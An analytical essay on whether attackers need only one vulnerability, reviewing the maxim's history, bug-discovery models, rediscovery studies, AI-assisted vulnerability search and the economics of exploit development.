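# Do attackers need only one hole? The security maxim and its economic rebuttals

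## What the maxim says and what it assumes

Computer security practitioners have long summed up the difficulty of their work in the maxim that a defender must close every hole, while an attacker needs to find only one. If that is right, defence looks nearly hopeless, because no large program is free of mistakes. Some economists and engineers think the maxim is wrong, or at least that it fits far fewer attacks than people suppose. An attacker who has found a hole still has to turn it into a working attack, get past any other defences, pick victims and usually make money, all of which takes effort. Defenders also benefit from scale, because one repair can protect everyone who installs it. The dispute has become more pressing now that AI systems do some of the work on both sides.

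### Holes, exploits and patches

The "holes" are vulnerabilities, flaws in a system that could let someone break its security. In *The Ethics of Vulnerability Research* (2008), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier traced most of them to programming mistakes, of which any large software package has thousands. Most of these mistakes never show up in normal use and are found only when somebody looks for them.

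A vulnerability does no harm by itself. Someone may first produce a proof of concept, which demonstrates that the flaw can be triggered, for instance with a file that crashes a program. An exploit is a working program or procedure that goes further and uses the vulnerability to gain something, such as control of the machine. A patch changes the software to remove the vulnerability.

Whether a vulnerability has a patch matters a great deal. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which the software's maintainers have not yet issued a fix, usually because they do not know of it. The name means that they have had zero days to respond. An N-day is a public vulnerability with a patch that some systems have not installed. A zero-day can become an N-day on the day its patch comes out, and it can remain one for years because, as Schneier noted, many systems never get patched.

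### The maxim in print

*Computers at Risk* (1991), a report on American computer security by a committee of the US National Research Council, contains an early written version of the maxim. The committee used the example of a safe with a noisy combination lock. The clicking is a vulnerability, since someone could record it and work out the combination. Safecrackers who know an expert eavesdropper are a threat. As a countermeasure, the owner plays loud recordings of random clicks whenever anyone opens the safe, and the safecrackers respond by using a computer to separate the live clicks from the recorded ones. The committee wrote that the attacker "must find but one of possibly multiple vulnerabilities", whereas the security specialist needs a countermeasure for each. It concluded that the advantage therefore lies heavily with the attacker "until very late in the mutual evolution of threat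 and countermeasure".

Later versions drop that last clause, which left room for the defender to catch up. The committee was describing one stage in a long contest. It also used the claim to argue that defenders have to build against attacks they can only guess at. If they wait for a successful attack, the damage comes first, and a countermeasure that changes a basic system can take years to deploy. Some of their effort will therefore go into stopping attacks that nobody ever tries.

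Ten years later, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson gave the idea its best-known image in *Why Information Security is Hard*. He compared defending a modern information system to defending the nineteenth-century Wild West, a huge territory with few people in it. Outlaws there "can strike anywhere", and the lawmen "have to defend everywhere" because they cannot know where the next raid will come. He supported the comparison with a calculation, using invented numbers, in which a part-time bug-hunter defeats a far richer defender. The paper's main argument was that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology does. Security economics, the field that later produced most of the rebuttals to the maxim, grew largely out of that argument.

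In *Writing Secure Code* (Microsoft Press, second edition December 2002), Michael Howard and David LeBlanc divide the attacker's advantage into four principles. The first is the maxim, quoted here from O'Reilly's listing of the book: "The defender must defend all points; the attacker can choose the weakest point." The others are that the defender can guard only against known attacks while the attacker can probe for unknown vulnerabilities, that the defender must be vigilant all the time while the attacker picks the moment, and that the defender must play by the rules while the attacker can play dirty. An attacker might have one of these advantages without the others.

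Fred Cohen (2003), in a review of *Writing Secure Code*, was unimpressed by the principles. Cohen responded to the one about playing by the rules by asking which rules those were, and saw the one about known attacks as an example of what goes wrong when designers have no model to work from. Cohen seems to mean that a design which rules out a whole class of flaws also stops attacks of that class that haven't been invented yet. The principles were still taught after the review. Maarten Everts, in *Why security (engineering)?*, a set of lecture slides for computer science students at the University of Twente, presents all four as the answer to why security is so hard.

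InformIT's *Is There a Security Problem in Computing?*, a sample chapter from the textbook *Security in Computing*, presents a closely related idea called the "principle of easiest penetration". Defenders must expect an intruder to use any available means, not necessarily the obvious one or the one they have guarded best. For example, a burglar will not attack a two-inch metal door if there is a window. The chapter describes researchers who reported a flaw in a wireless security system to its chief designer. The designer agreed that the attack would work but thought no attacker would try it, an assumption that contradicts the principle.

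The word "easiest", though, implies that attackers compare how much effort each way in takes, which the maxim leaves out. A burglar who picks the window because it is easier than the door may also pick a house that is easier to break into.

Some writers hedged the claim. Barnum (2007), in a paper for the Black Hat security conference, asked builders to protect against every *relevant* vulnerability and wrote that attackers *often* need only one. In everyday use, people dropped these hedges. In 2018 the engineer Alex Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, gave the current form as "Attackers just need one vulnerability, defenders need to be perfect", and thought it might be the most repeated truism in the field.

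### Why security people find it natural

Part of the maxim's appeal comes from how security people learn to think. Engineers mostly ask how to make a thing work, while people with the security mindset habitually ask how to make it fail. Schneier's *The Security Mindset* (2008) illustrates this with an ant farm that came with a card to send in for the ants. A friend was surprised that ants could come by post; Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address a stranger wrote on the card. Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* took up the objection that a few ants do no harm, since people with the mindset are slow to dismiss a failure just because it looks harmless. Designers tend to do the opposite. Adam Shostack (2008), in *The Discipline of "think like an attacker"*, observed that people who know and like their own system spend their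 time on reasons why it is secure, and doubted that telling them to think like an attacker would change this. To a reviewer with the mindset, a design is broken as soon as somebody shows one way to break it, and no list of reasons for its soundness is ever complete. The maxim is a short step from there, but that step goes from "this design has a flaw" to "this attacker will win", and a design review doesn't show what the attack would cost or whether anyone would bother.

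### The maxim as a formula

Suppose that a system has *n* holes, and that an attacker finds and can use each of them with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The attacker fails at any one hole with probability 1 − *p*, and fails at all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of a breach is what remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The maxim has force because a defender who wants to be nearly safe has to close nearly every hole. Suppose there are *n* = 100 holes, each with a *p* = 1% chance of leading to a breach. The chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the defender closes fifty of the holes, the chance falls to just under 40%. Closing ninety still leaves it near 10%, and to reach 1% the defender has to close all but one.

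Taken literally, "only one" means that *p* equals 1 in the formula, so any hole makes a breach certain and only a system with none is secure. Gaynor objected to this all-or-nothing view, on which every sizeable system counts as insecure and no measure short of perfection is worth having. If *p* is below 1, the defender can also reduce the chance of a breach by lowering *p*. For small values of *p*, that chance depends almost entirely on the product of *n* and *p*, so making every hole half as likely to be usable helps about as much as closing half of them. Gaynor pointed to defences that work this way, making vulnerabilities harder to exploit without removing any.

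Independence is a shakier assumption than it looks. Andy Ozment found in a Cambridge dissertation on models of vulnerability discovery that modellers often assume it without stating it or checking that it holds. Without independence, the chance of a breach can vary widely even when *p* = 1% for every hole. If a single skill or tool reveals either all hundred holes or none, the chance is only 1%. If each attacker is certain to find exactly one hole, with all hundred equally likely, the chance is 100%.

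Five further assumptions concern the people involved:

1. Attempts cost nothing. There is no price anywhere in the formula, so the attacker tries every hole whatever the prize is worth.
2. The attacker never gives up, and never leaves for an easier target.
3. Any hole reaches the goal. Getting in anywhere counts as getting what one came for.
4. A failed attempt teaches the defender nothing. The ninetieth try is no harder than the first, and nobody has called the police in between.
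5. There is one attacker for each defender, so attackers do not have to choose among victims and defenders do not share repairs.

The economic rebuttals each deny one or more of these assumptions. Gaynor argues instead that defenders are winning as long as finding a vulnerability and exploiting it undetected costs more than the protected assets are worth, a cost that the formula leaves out. Gaynor also assumes that defenders monitor their systems, so they learn something from a failed attempt and a single slip can give an intruder away (the "intruder's dilemma"). In *The Defender's Dilemma*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Libicki, Ablon and Webb (2015) likewise assume that malicious hackers weigh effort against gain. They add that in many attacks, the attacker first gets into an ordinary user's computer and then has to move through the network to the real target, so a hole in the first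 computer is not enough. Cormac Herley criticizes the pairing of one attacker with one defender.

Most of the assumptions hold for one kind of adversary. In an appendix to its 1991 report, the National Research Council described what it called a high-grade threat, an opponent who runs an attack as an industrial enterprise. Such an opponent raises the money in advance, employs a full-time staff and is patient. It can get a duplicate of the target system and experiment on that, so its failures alert nobody. It deliberately looks for the most obscure vulnerability, because it can use that one for longest. The committee thought designers could ignore large classes of vulnerabilities when defending against ordinary criminals, who take the easiest way in. High-grade attackers had historically been governments' intelligence services. Libicki and colleagues made the same distinction a quarter of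 a century later, writing that an organization needs a nearly impenetrable system when a state's intelligence apparatus is determined to get in. For other attackers, a system that is merely hard to break into may already be unprofitable to attack.

Even in 1991, the committee did not take the maxim to require perfect security. In the report's second chapter, *Concepts of Information Security*, it called security "a weak-link phenomenon", meaning that a defence is only as strong as its weakest part. But it also compared planning a security programme to buying insurance, where the buyer weighs the value of the assets and the likelihood of attack against the price of protection. The eighteen chief information security officers whom Libicki and colleagues later interviewed were gloomier. They felt that attackers had the upper hand and would keep it, though this is only the impression of a small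 group.

### One server, two opponents, or everybody

In *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* (2021), Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict at Columbia University, quoted the 1991 sentence about finding "but one" vulnerability as an example of conventional wisdom. He argued that people should ask under what conditions attackers and defenders each have the advantage, instead of asking which side has it. The answer depends on the scale. Healey distinguished five scales: a single asset (one computer, network or piece of software), a specific attacker against a specific defender, the whole of cyberspace with everyone in it, and two that concern rivalry between states and their military or intelligence services.

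Healey's example was log4j, a logging component that programmers had built into an enormous amount of software. A vulnerability in it became public in December 2021 and affected hundreds of millions of devices. Patching one machine is defending an asset. If Russian military intelligence exploits the vulnerability to disrupt a particular victim, that is a contest between two opponents. The worldwide push to patch tens of millions of machines belongs to the largest scale.

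For a single asset the maxim can be nearly true. If a server is exposed to the internet and runs an unpatched log4j, that one hole may be enough to let an attacker in. The maxim is less clearly true of a contest between two opponents. When the Russian military hacking group Sandworm disrupted a control centre of Ukraine's electricity grid, its target was the power supply, and access to an office computer would not have been enough to disrupt it. How much an attacker can achieve with one hole in such a case depends on the defender's other defences and the attacker's skill.

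The maxim can hold for organizations as a group even when it fails for each one individually. Suppose ten thousand organizations each run an independent 0.1% risk of a breach in a given month. The formula gives a chance above 99.99% that at least one is breached. Someone who counts breaches in the news will conclude that attackers always get through, even though each organization has a 99.9% chance of avoiding a breach that month.

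Healey did think that attackers had held the advantage at this scale for decades, but largely for reasons that have little to do with the number of holes in any one system. The internet's designers put availability ahead of security, and so many people run the same software that an attacker can reuse one attack against many victims. A single intrusion at the software company SolarWinds directly affected 18,000 companies. Defenders can also protect many people at once, and Healey cited Windows Update, which improves the security of all its users together. Defenders have made progress in some areas too. The internet once had two exchange points, where networks hand traffic to one another, and 13 root servers, which support its address book. By 2021 it had more than 1,100 exchange points and 600 root servers, and bringing down the whole internet had become much harder.

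## Finding a hole: who gets there first

An attacker who needs only one hole still has to find it before the defender finds and closes it. Defenders can often search far more than attackers can, but they can still fail to find the hole first. In Anderson's calculation about the part-time bug-hunter, the defender loses despite searching ten thousand times as hard as the attacker.

### Paddy and Brian

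In Anderson's example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to get the list of informers in Belfast. Brian's job is to stop him. The computer runs a large product such as Windows 2000, with 1,000,000 bugs, each with a mean time between failures of 1,000,000,000 hours, so a tester would need that long, on average, to find any particular bug. Paddy has a day job and can do only 1,000 hours of testing a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of people with PhDs, control of the commercial evaluation laboratories and help from allied governments, which together give him 10,000,000 hours a year.

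Paddy's thousand hours are a millionth of a billion, so he has a one-in-a-million chance of finding any given bug in a year. Since there are a million bugs, he can expect to find one. Brian's ten million hours are a hundredth of a billion, so he finds about 1% of the bugs, or 10,000, and there is about a 1% chance that Paddy's bug is among them.

Anderson's paper gives different figures, with Brian finding 100,000 bugs and having a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. Those figures would be right if Brian had 100 million hours a year, so they look like a slip. The slip weakens Anderson's own case, because the correct probability that Paddy's bug is still open is 99%, not 90%. Anderson also wrote that Brian would find the bug after ten years, by which time Paddy would have found nine more. But Brian would have found only about a tenth of all the bugs by then, so he would probably know about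 just one of Paddy's ten. He would need 69 years to have an even chance of finding one particular bug.

Anderson's explanation was that Paddy has "thermodynamics on his side". Paddy doesn't need to be clever or lucky, because there are so many bugs that two people searching at random rarely find the same one, and Brian can't know which one Paddy has found.

Anderson considered three ways out of this problem. One is that perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. Paddy would then need a century, on average, to find a useful one alone, so he would have to recruit a hundred volunteers or swap information with other bug hunters. Even so, the group's 100,000 hours a year would be only a hundredth of Brian's.

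Alternatively, one fix might remove many bugs at once. If half of the security-critical bugs are stack overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, a new compiler (the tool that turns source code into a working program) might get rid of them all. Even that achievement would only halve the number of bugs that Paddy finds.

The last escape, which can do much more than the others, is to make the security-critical part of the system so small that testers can find all of its bugs. Suppose that this part is a thousandth of the product and has a thousandth of the bugs, and that each bug takes a thousandth of the time to find because there is less code to search. Brian's ten million hours are then ten times the average time needed to find a given bug. He would miss about one bug in 22,000, so he would probably find all thousand. Anderson doubted that software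 companies would build systems this way, because a small critical core makes applications harder to write and operating system companies compete to attract application developers.

### When both sides search harder

The example generalizes. Let *N* be the number of bugs, and let *a* and *b* be the attacker's and the defender's efforts, each measured as hours of searching divided by the mean time it takes to discover a given bug. If bugs turn up at random, the attacker has missed a given bug with probability e^(−*a*), and so has found it with probability 1 − e^(−*a*). The defender has missed it with probability e^(−*b*). A bug is only useful to the attacker if the attacker has found it and the defender hasn't. Assuming that the two search independently and that the defender fixes every bug on finding it, the attacker's expected stock of unpatched bugs is

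*N*(1 − e^(−*a*))e^(−*b*)

After one year, Paddy's *a* is 10^−6 and Brian's *b* is 10^−2, which gives a stock of about one bug. Multiplying both efforts by the same number *k* keeps Brian's advantage at ten thousand to one.

| *k* | Bugs Paddy has found | Share of bugs Brian has missed | Paddy's unpatched stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99% | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 37% | 37 |
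| 300 | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.05 |

At first, Brian misses nearly every bug, so nearly all of Paddy's finds stay useful and doubling both efforts almost doubles the stock. This is sparse search, in which each side finds only a small share of the bugs. The search becomes dense when Brian starts to find most of them. Paddy's finds still grow in proportion to effort, but the share of them that Brian has missed shrinks exponentially. The stock peaks at *b* = 1, when Brian has found 63% of the bugs, and falls back to one when *k* is about 650. At *k* = 1,000, Brian has missed only about 45 of the million bugs, and Paddy's thousand finds are unlikely to include any of them.

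The maxim requires only one hole, so the chance that Paddy has at least one unpatched bug matters more than the size of the stock. That chance is about 63% at the start, almost 100% at *k* = 100 and less than 5% at *k* = 1,000. Either the maxim or its opposite can therefore hold for the same two people and the same software, depending on how much they search.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, found the same rise and fall with a slightly different formula. If the attacker has the resources to find *A* of the *N* vulnerabilities and the defender *D*, the attacker can expect to have

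min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

zero-days. The min terms are there because nobody can find more vulnerabilities than exist. In this version, a searcher never wastes time on a flaw they already know about, so a defender with enough resources finds every last one. With ten vulnerabilities and equal effort on both sides, the attacker's stock rises to 2.5 when each side has found five, and falls to zero when each has found all ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive.

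They compare searching for bugs to defending against a ground invasion. An attacker can walk around a wall that covers half of a border, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful. France left such a gap in 1940, when the Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian frontier. But they doubt that the defender ever catches up in missile defence. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, so doubling the missiles on both sides doubles the number that get through, and a ship can't surround itself with a wall of interceptors because they would get in one another's way. Searching for bugs is more like defending the border, because there are only so many places to attack, and a defender who fully covers one of them stops attacks there.

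Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a better search tool as equivalent to more effort by everyone who uses it, so automated bug-finding should help attackers at first and defenders later, all else being equal. But they add that automated tools may lead both sides to the same vulnerabilities more often than people using varied methods would find them. This would favour defenders from the start, because they can fix the flaws that both sides find. They therefore call the short-run effect ambiguous.

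### What breaks the result

Real bugs are not equally hard to find. Suppose that one in ten of Anderson's million bugs takes a hundred times as long to find as the rest. At *k* = 1,000, Brian has cleared out the easy bugs, but Paddy can still expect to have 0.9 hard bugs. At *k* = 10,000, that number reaches a second, lower peak of 3.7 and then collapses. A third group of still harder bugs could produce another peak later.

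Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* uses a model in which some bugs are harder to find than others. Testers find the most obvious bugs first, though they sometimes get lucky with a harder one. The chance that the software fails its next test falls roughly as *K*/*t*, where *t* is the amount of testing so far and *K* depends on the quality of the original code. This is much slower than the exponential decline in the table. If the defender has already done *D* hours of testing, an attacker who does *A* hours (with *A* much smaller than *D*) should find about *K* × *A*/*D* bugs that the defender missed. If both sides did a thousand times as much testing, this number would stay the same, so more searching by everyone would help neither side.

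That cannot go on for ever if the number of bugs is finite, because the defender eventually reaches the hardest ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe tried adding diminishing returns to their model and still got the rise and fall. But the *K*/*t* pattern holds over a wide range of effort, possibly over all the effort anybody could afford when people did the searching. Anderson noted that the bug databases then available were consistent with very slow progress. Eric Rescorla analysed those databases in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005) and doubted that looking for vulnerabilities did defenders much good.

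Attackers can also choose where to search instead of searching at random. Fuzzing is an automated way to look for bugs by feeding a program junk data to see whether it crashes. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, points out that attackers concentrate on code they know nobody has fuzzed, and for open-source projects they can look up which code that is. Suppose that Brian never examines 1% of the code, and that Paddy spends all his time there and finds each bug 100 times as fast because he has 1% as much code to search. At *k* = 1,000, Paddy would then have about 950 unpatched bugs instead of 0.05. I find this the most damaging objection, because extra effort by Brian doesn't help unless some of it goes to the neglected code.

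Attackers may also find more bugs per hour than defenders. Anderson thought that hostile testers find far more than evaluators paid by the vendor. When Sky TV enciphered the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, so they put considerable effort into breaking the system. Such motivation matters less once search is dense. If Paddy were ten times as productive, he would have ten times the stock, but at *k* = 1,000 that is still only half a bug.

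New code is a bigger problem for the defender, because nobody has searched it yet. Software companies keep adding features, and Anderson expected the newest code to account for most of a system's failures. Defenders can reach dense search only if they find vulnerabilities faster than programmers create them, and the new bugs in each release might roughly cancel out the fixes made since the last one.

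Finally, the formula assumes that attackers can no longer use a bug as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, somebody has to write a fix and users have to install it. Anderson cited a 1985 study by Adams in which IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. By the time Anderson was writing, most network attacks used published vulnerabilities that already had patches.

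### How often two people find the same flaw

Some defenders prefer to keep a flaw secret rather than have it fixed. Anderson imagined the head of an American intelligence agency whose staff have found a way to break into Windows 2000. Reporting it to Microsoft would protect 250 million Americans, while keeping quiet would let the agency spy on 500 million Europeans and Japanese. Whether secrecy is reckless depends largely on how likely somebody else is to find the same flaw, and most measurements of that likelihood come from this debate.

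For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart obtained a private group's records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the vulnerabilities in the group's stockpile. The share was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the whole fourteen years. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before the underlying vulnerability became public, though a quarter lasted less than a year and a half. Ablon and Bogart suggested that people who build exploits in private look for different flaws and use different methods than people who intend to publish.

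In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, gave a much shorter lifetime, with an average closer to one year and a maximum of three. The two averages may describe different kinds of exploits, since those that Ablon and Bogart's group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raised a more basic problem with the study, which measured only how often vulnerabilities become public. A foreign intelligence service that finds the same flaw will keep it secret, so secret stockpiles could overlap more than the study suggests. But public discovery is close to the right measure for the race between Paddy and Brian, because it is what usually leads to a patch.

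Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead used public records to count how often two different parties reported the same serious vulnerability to the software's developers. They found that this had happened to 12.7% of 2,679 vulnerabilities. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. It was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but that figure rests on two duplicates among 57 records.

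These are the revised results. In the first version, published in July 2017, 468 of 3,397 Chrome records had duplicates. Dave Aitel checked the 468 and reported in *something is very wrong with belfer bug* (2017) that in the vast majority, Google's automated fuzzing system had reported the same bug repeatedly. He thought only about 45 were genuine, which would put the rate at 1.3%. Within days, Herr and Schneier (2017) accepted in *What You See Is What You Get* that they had misread the Chrome labels. They also withdrew a claim about the vulnerabilities that the US government keeps secret, whose contents nobody outside government knows. They had claimed that rediscovery of these might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year.

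Part of the disagreement remained after the correction. Aitel did not count a bug as rediscovered when a person at Google and Google's fuzzer had both found it. Herr and colleagues agreed that two finds by the same organization don't count, but they did count bugs found by both the fuzzer and an outsider, since attackers can run fuzzers too. They were right to count these for the purposes of the race, because Brian can fix a bug that his machine finds. But their rate partly reflects how many bugs are easy for machines to find.

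The revised rates could still be wrong in either direction. People rarely report a bug after its patch comes out, so the count misses later rediscoveries, and some projects don't record duplicates properly. Two teams found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, but the project's records credit only one. Other errors inflate the count, because some people submit the same bug under several names to collect extra rewards. Searchers also look where others have found flaws. Several of the Android duplicates involved Stagefright, a media component that attracted attention after researchers announced serious flaws in it in 2015.

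Even so, the two studies found very different rediscovery rates within about three months: 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android, against less than 1% in Ablon and Bogart's data. Herr and colleagues complained that Ablon and Bogart's dataset was small and secret, with reliable dates for only about 127 vulnerabilities. But the samples also differed, because Ablon and Bogart's data came from a group that had selected flaws it could turn into working exploits, while the developers' records used by Herr and colleagues contain whatever people happened to report.

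Both sets of numbers suggest that the search for bugs was sparse. In the formula, the chance that the defender has found a given bug is 1 − e^(−*b*), so a rediscovery rate of 5.76% corresponds to a *b* of about 0.06, and Android's 21.9% to about 0.25. Even the 40% over fourteen years gives only 0.5, half the value at the peak. If the formula is roughly right, more searching by everybody would have helped attackers in those years. The defenders' work is still useful, because attackers can no longer use the bugs that defenders find and fix. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a later study of Chromium (the open-source project behind Chrome) and Firefox, used rediscovery rates to estimate how hard bugs are to find, and concluded that finding and patching them makes the attacker's search harder.

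### From sparse to dense search

Chauvin argued in 2026 that AI is ending the sparse era, in which looking for vulnerabilities took so much skilled labour that attackers and defenders each covered a small part of the world's software. Fuzzing changed this less than people had hoped, because somebody has to set it up for each program and it misses many kinds of flaw. Many important projects have fuzzed little of their code. An AI model that can read source code is much easier to apply widely. Chauvin's example is Project Glasswing, which used Anthropic's model Mythos Preview to look for flaws in software already in use.

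Chauvin estimates that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and techniques such as fuzzing, probably found 70–80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed. This is a judgement, since nobody can count the flaws that remain, and Chauvin invites other specialists to disagree. Chauvin reasons that Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws largely because nobody had looked for them in most of that code. Exploits can be very difficult to write, but vulnerabilities are often easy to spot for someone looking for them in the right piece of code. Chauvin thinks the severe ones in particular tend to be easy to find.

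The opposing view is that each new generation of models will find more elaborate vulnerabilities, as in the example where clearing out one group of bugs leaves a harder one behind. Chauvin calls this view reasonable too, and suggests that the harder group could include programs using memory they have already freed, errors that appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order, and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. Chauvin is least sure how far the last kind goes. The list of severe flaws may also grow without any new bugs, because a skilled attacker can combine several minor bugs into one serious exploit, as Herr and Schneier pointed out.

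Even if Chauvin's estimate is right, defenders are only a little past the peak. Finding 70–80% of the flaws corresponds to a *b* of 1.2 to 1.6. An attacker who searched the same code equally well but independently would also find 70–80%, and the defender would have missed 20–30% of those. That would leave the attacker with 16–21% of all the severe flaws, compared with a maximum of 25% for two equal searchers. To cut the share they miss to 1%, defenders would need three or four times as much effort, or more if the remaining flaws are harder to find.

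Much therefore depends on whether the two searches are independent. Chauvin expects that attackers and defenders who use the same model on the same code would find many of the same flaws. If they found the same ones, a defender who searched first and fixed every flaw they found would leave the attacker with nothing to find, even though 20–30% of the flaws remained. An attacker with a better model or a different way of searching could still find some of those.

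Chauvin also expects developers to run these searches before they release software, which would deal with flaws in new code. Flaws in software already in use are harder to handle, because a published patch reveals the flaw to anyone who studies it. Chauvin therefore expects a bumpy transition in 2026 and 2027, though defenders should benefit in the long run.

Chauvin concludes from the estimate that no future model will ever find as many latent vulnerabilities as Mythos Preview did. This follows only for the code that Mythos Preview reviewed, since a later model could find more by examining software that nobody has searched. If 70–80% of the severe flaws in the reviewed code have already been found, those left for all later models to find equal only 25–43% of the number already found. If later models find more than 43%, the code had more flaws than Chauvin thought.

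## Turning a flaw into a working attack

As far as anyone can tell, attackers never use most of the vulnerabilities that people find. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists vulnerabilities for which it has evidence of real attacks. It added 245 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* (2026). About 4,000 of the vulnerabilities published that year were rated "critical", so attackers seem to have used roughly 6% of the worst ones.

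That ratio is only a rough guide. Some of the 245 date from earlier years or have a lower rating, so they aren't among the 4,000. Some of the 4,000 may join the list later, because CISA waits for evidence of an attack. The list also misses many exploited vulnerabilities. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 884 vulnerabilities with their first evidence of attacks in 2025, using the wider records of VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation.

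The share is smaller among all known vulnerabilities. More than 48,000 entered CVE, the main public catalogue, in 2025. VulnCheck (2026) found that 26% of those with a 2025 CVE number had a public proof of concept or exploit details by the end of the year, but that attackers had used only 1%. It attributed much of the growth in published code to AI and noted that some of that code didn't work. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published in those months, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

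Even among the vulnerabilities that attackers use, most attacks target only a few. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) cites data from a million internet users in which, for most types of software, 10% of the vulnerabilities accounted for 90% of the attacks.

### From a crash to a dependable exploit

The share is small partly because exploits are hard to build. Someone whose proof of concept crashes a program still has to turn the crash into what exploit writers call a primitive, a small, repeatable power over the program, such as reading memory that should be out of reach. Combining several primitives may let the attacker run their own code. But browsers and other hardened programs handle risky code inside a walled-off area called a sandbox. Even an attacker who controls everything in the sandbox still has to get out of it, which may take a second vulnerability.

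An exploit that works in a laboratory can also fail on a target with a different software version or different settings. A failed attempt may alert the defender, so attackers want exploits that work nearly every time. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, point out that a team can get stuck at any stage. It may search for months without finding a suitable bug, find one that gives no useful primitive, or finish an exploit that the target's defences block.

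Prices suggest that working exploits were scarce. In 2024, the exploit broker Crowdfense published offers of $5–7 million for iPhone zero-days, up to $5 million for Android and up to $3 million for Chrome, according to Pesoli and colleagues. Offers had risen as the big technology companies hardened their products. Crowdfense may not have bought any exploits at these prices, which also cover secrecy and exclusive use, so the figures overstate what an exploit costs to make. Still, if many people had been able to make one, competition between sellers should have kept the price far below a million dollars.

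### The work-averse attacker

A government may pay millions to get into one particular phone. Criminals who attack whoever happens to be vulnerable have much less reason to. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) studies these mass attackers. It assumes that developing a new exploit takes a lot of work, however many machines the attacker then uses it on, while maintaining an old one takes almost none. Attackers therefore put off developing a new exploit for as long as the old one still works on enough machines.

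Suppose that 100,000 machines run the same program, and that each month owners patch 10% of the machines still vulnerable to an attacker's current exploit. After one month the exploit still works on 90,000 machines, so an exploit for a second, unpatched flaw in the program would add only 10,000. If the second exploit costs $5,000 to develop and each added machine is worth ten cents, the attacker needs 50,000 added machines to break even, which takes nearly seven months. If the cost fell to $500, the attacker would need only 5,000 and would wait about two weeks.

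Allodi and colleagues set this up as an optimization. The attacker chooses when to add each new exploit so as to maximize total profit, with later profits counting for less. For the next exploit, the waiting time is

*T* = (1/δ) × log(*C*/*r* − *M* × δ/(λ + δ))

Here *C* is the cost of developing the exploit, *r* is the revenue from each machine, and *M* is the number of machines that the new exploit reaches and the old ones don't. λ is the rate at which owners patch, and δ is the attacker's discount rate. The attacker waits longer if the exploit costs more, and less if each machine brings in more revenue or the exploit reaches more new machines. When *C*/*r* goes to zero, the attacker is all-powerful and may use any vulnerability at any time, as conventional security models and the maxim both assume.

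The formula is less sound than the idea behind it. In the paper's equations, the new exploit's revenue adds to the old one's, so an attacker who only maximized profit would develop the new exploit immediately if it were profitable and otherwise never. The finite wait comes from an extra condition, that the attacker acts when the gain from further delay has fallen to the revenue from a single machine. In the example with invented numbers, waiting makes sense without that condition because the two exploits compete for the same machines.

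Three predictions follow from the model. Mass attackers should exploit only one vulnerability in each version of a program, since a second would reach few new machines. They should prefer vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit. And they should wait at least 100 days before taking up new ones, assuming ordinary discount rates. If the first prediction is right, a defender who faces only mass attackers could remove most of the danger from a version by blocking the one exploit in circulation, without closing every hole. Allodi and colleagues suggest doing this for industrial control systems that their owners can't update.

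### Two million attack records

Allodi and colleagues tested the predictions on records from Symantec's security software, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years. They built about 2.3 million observations, each a pair of successive attacks on similar machines and the time between them. The data set dates from 2013, so it shows how attackers behaved when people wrote all the exploits.

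In every category of software, the second attack most often used the same vulnerability as the first. When a second attack used a different vulnerability in the same plug-in, it usually targeted a different version, as the model predicts. In server software, attacks on a second vulnerability were about as common in the same version as in a different one. In Internet Explorer, contrary to the prediction, attackers more often used a second vulnerability in the same version, entirely because of one pair of vulnerabilities in Internet Explorer 7. The published exploit for one was little more than a rearranged copy of the exploit for the other, so the second took almost no work to make. This exception fits the model well, and it suggests what might happen if every exploit were that easy to make.

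New exploits spread slowly. In *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, an earlier working paper on the same data, Allodi and colleagues found that more than two years passed before attacks on new vulnerabilities outnumbered repeats of old attacks. A complete turnover of exploits took three or four years. Even when two attacks came 1,000 days apart, the second used the same exploit in about 20% of cases.

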